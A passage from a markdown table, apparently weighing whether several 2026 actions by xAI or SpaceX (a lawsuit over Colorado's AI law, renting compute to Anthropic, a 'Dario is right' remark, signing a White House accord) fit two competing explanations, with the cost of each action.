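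| Suing over Colorado's law, April 2026 | No | Legal fees | **Fits both** |
| Renting computing power to Anthropic, from May 2026 | Indirectly | Nothing; SpaceX earns about $15 billion a year | **Fits both**, if the rivalry is mainly with OpenAI |
| "Dario is right", September 2026 | Yes | Nothing | **Fits both** |
| Signing the White House accord, September 2026 | Yes | Little, unless xAI hires a demanding auditor | **Fits both** |
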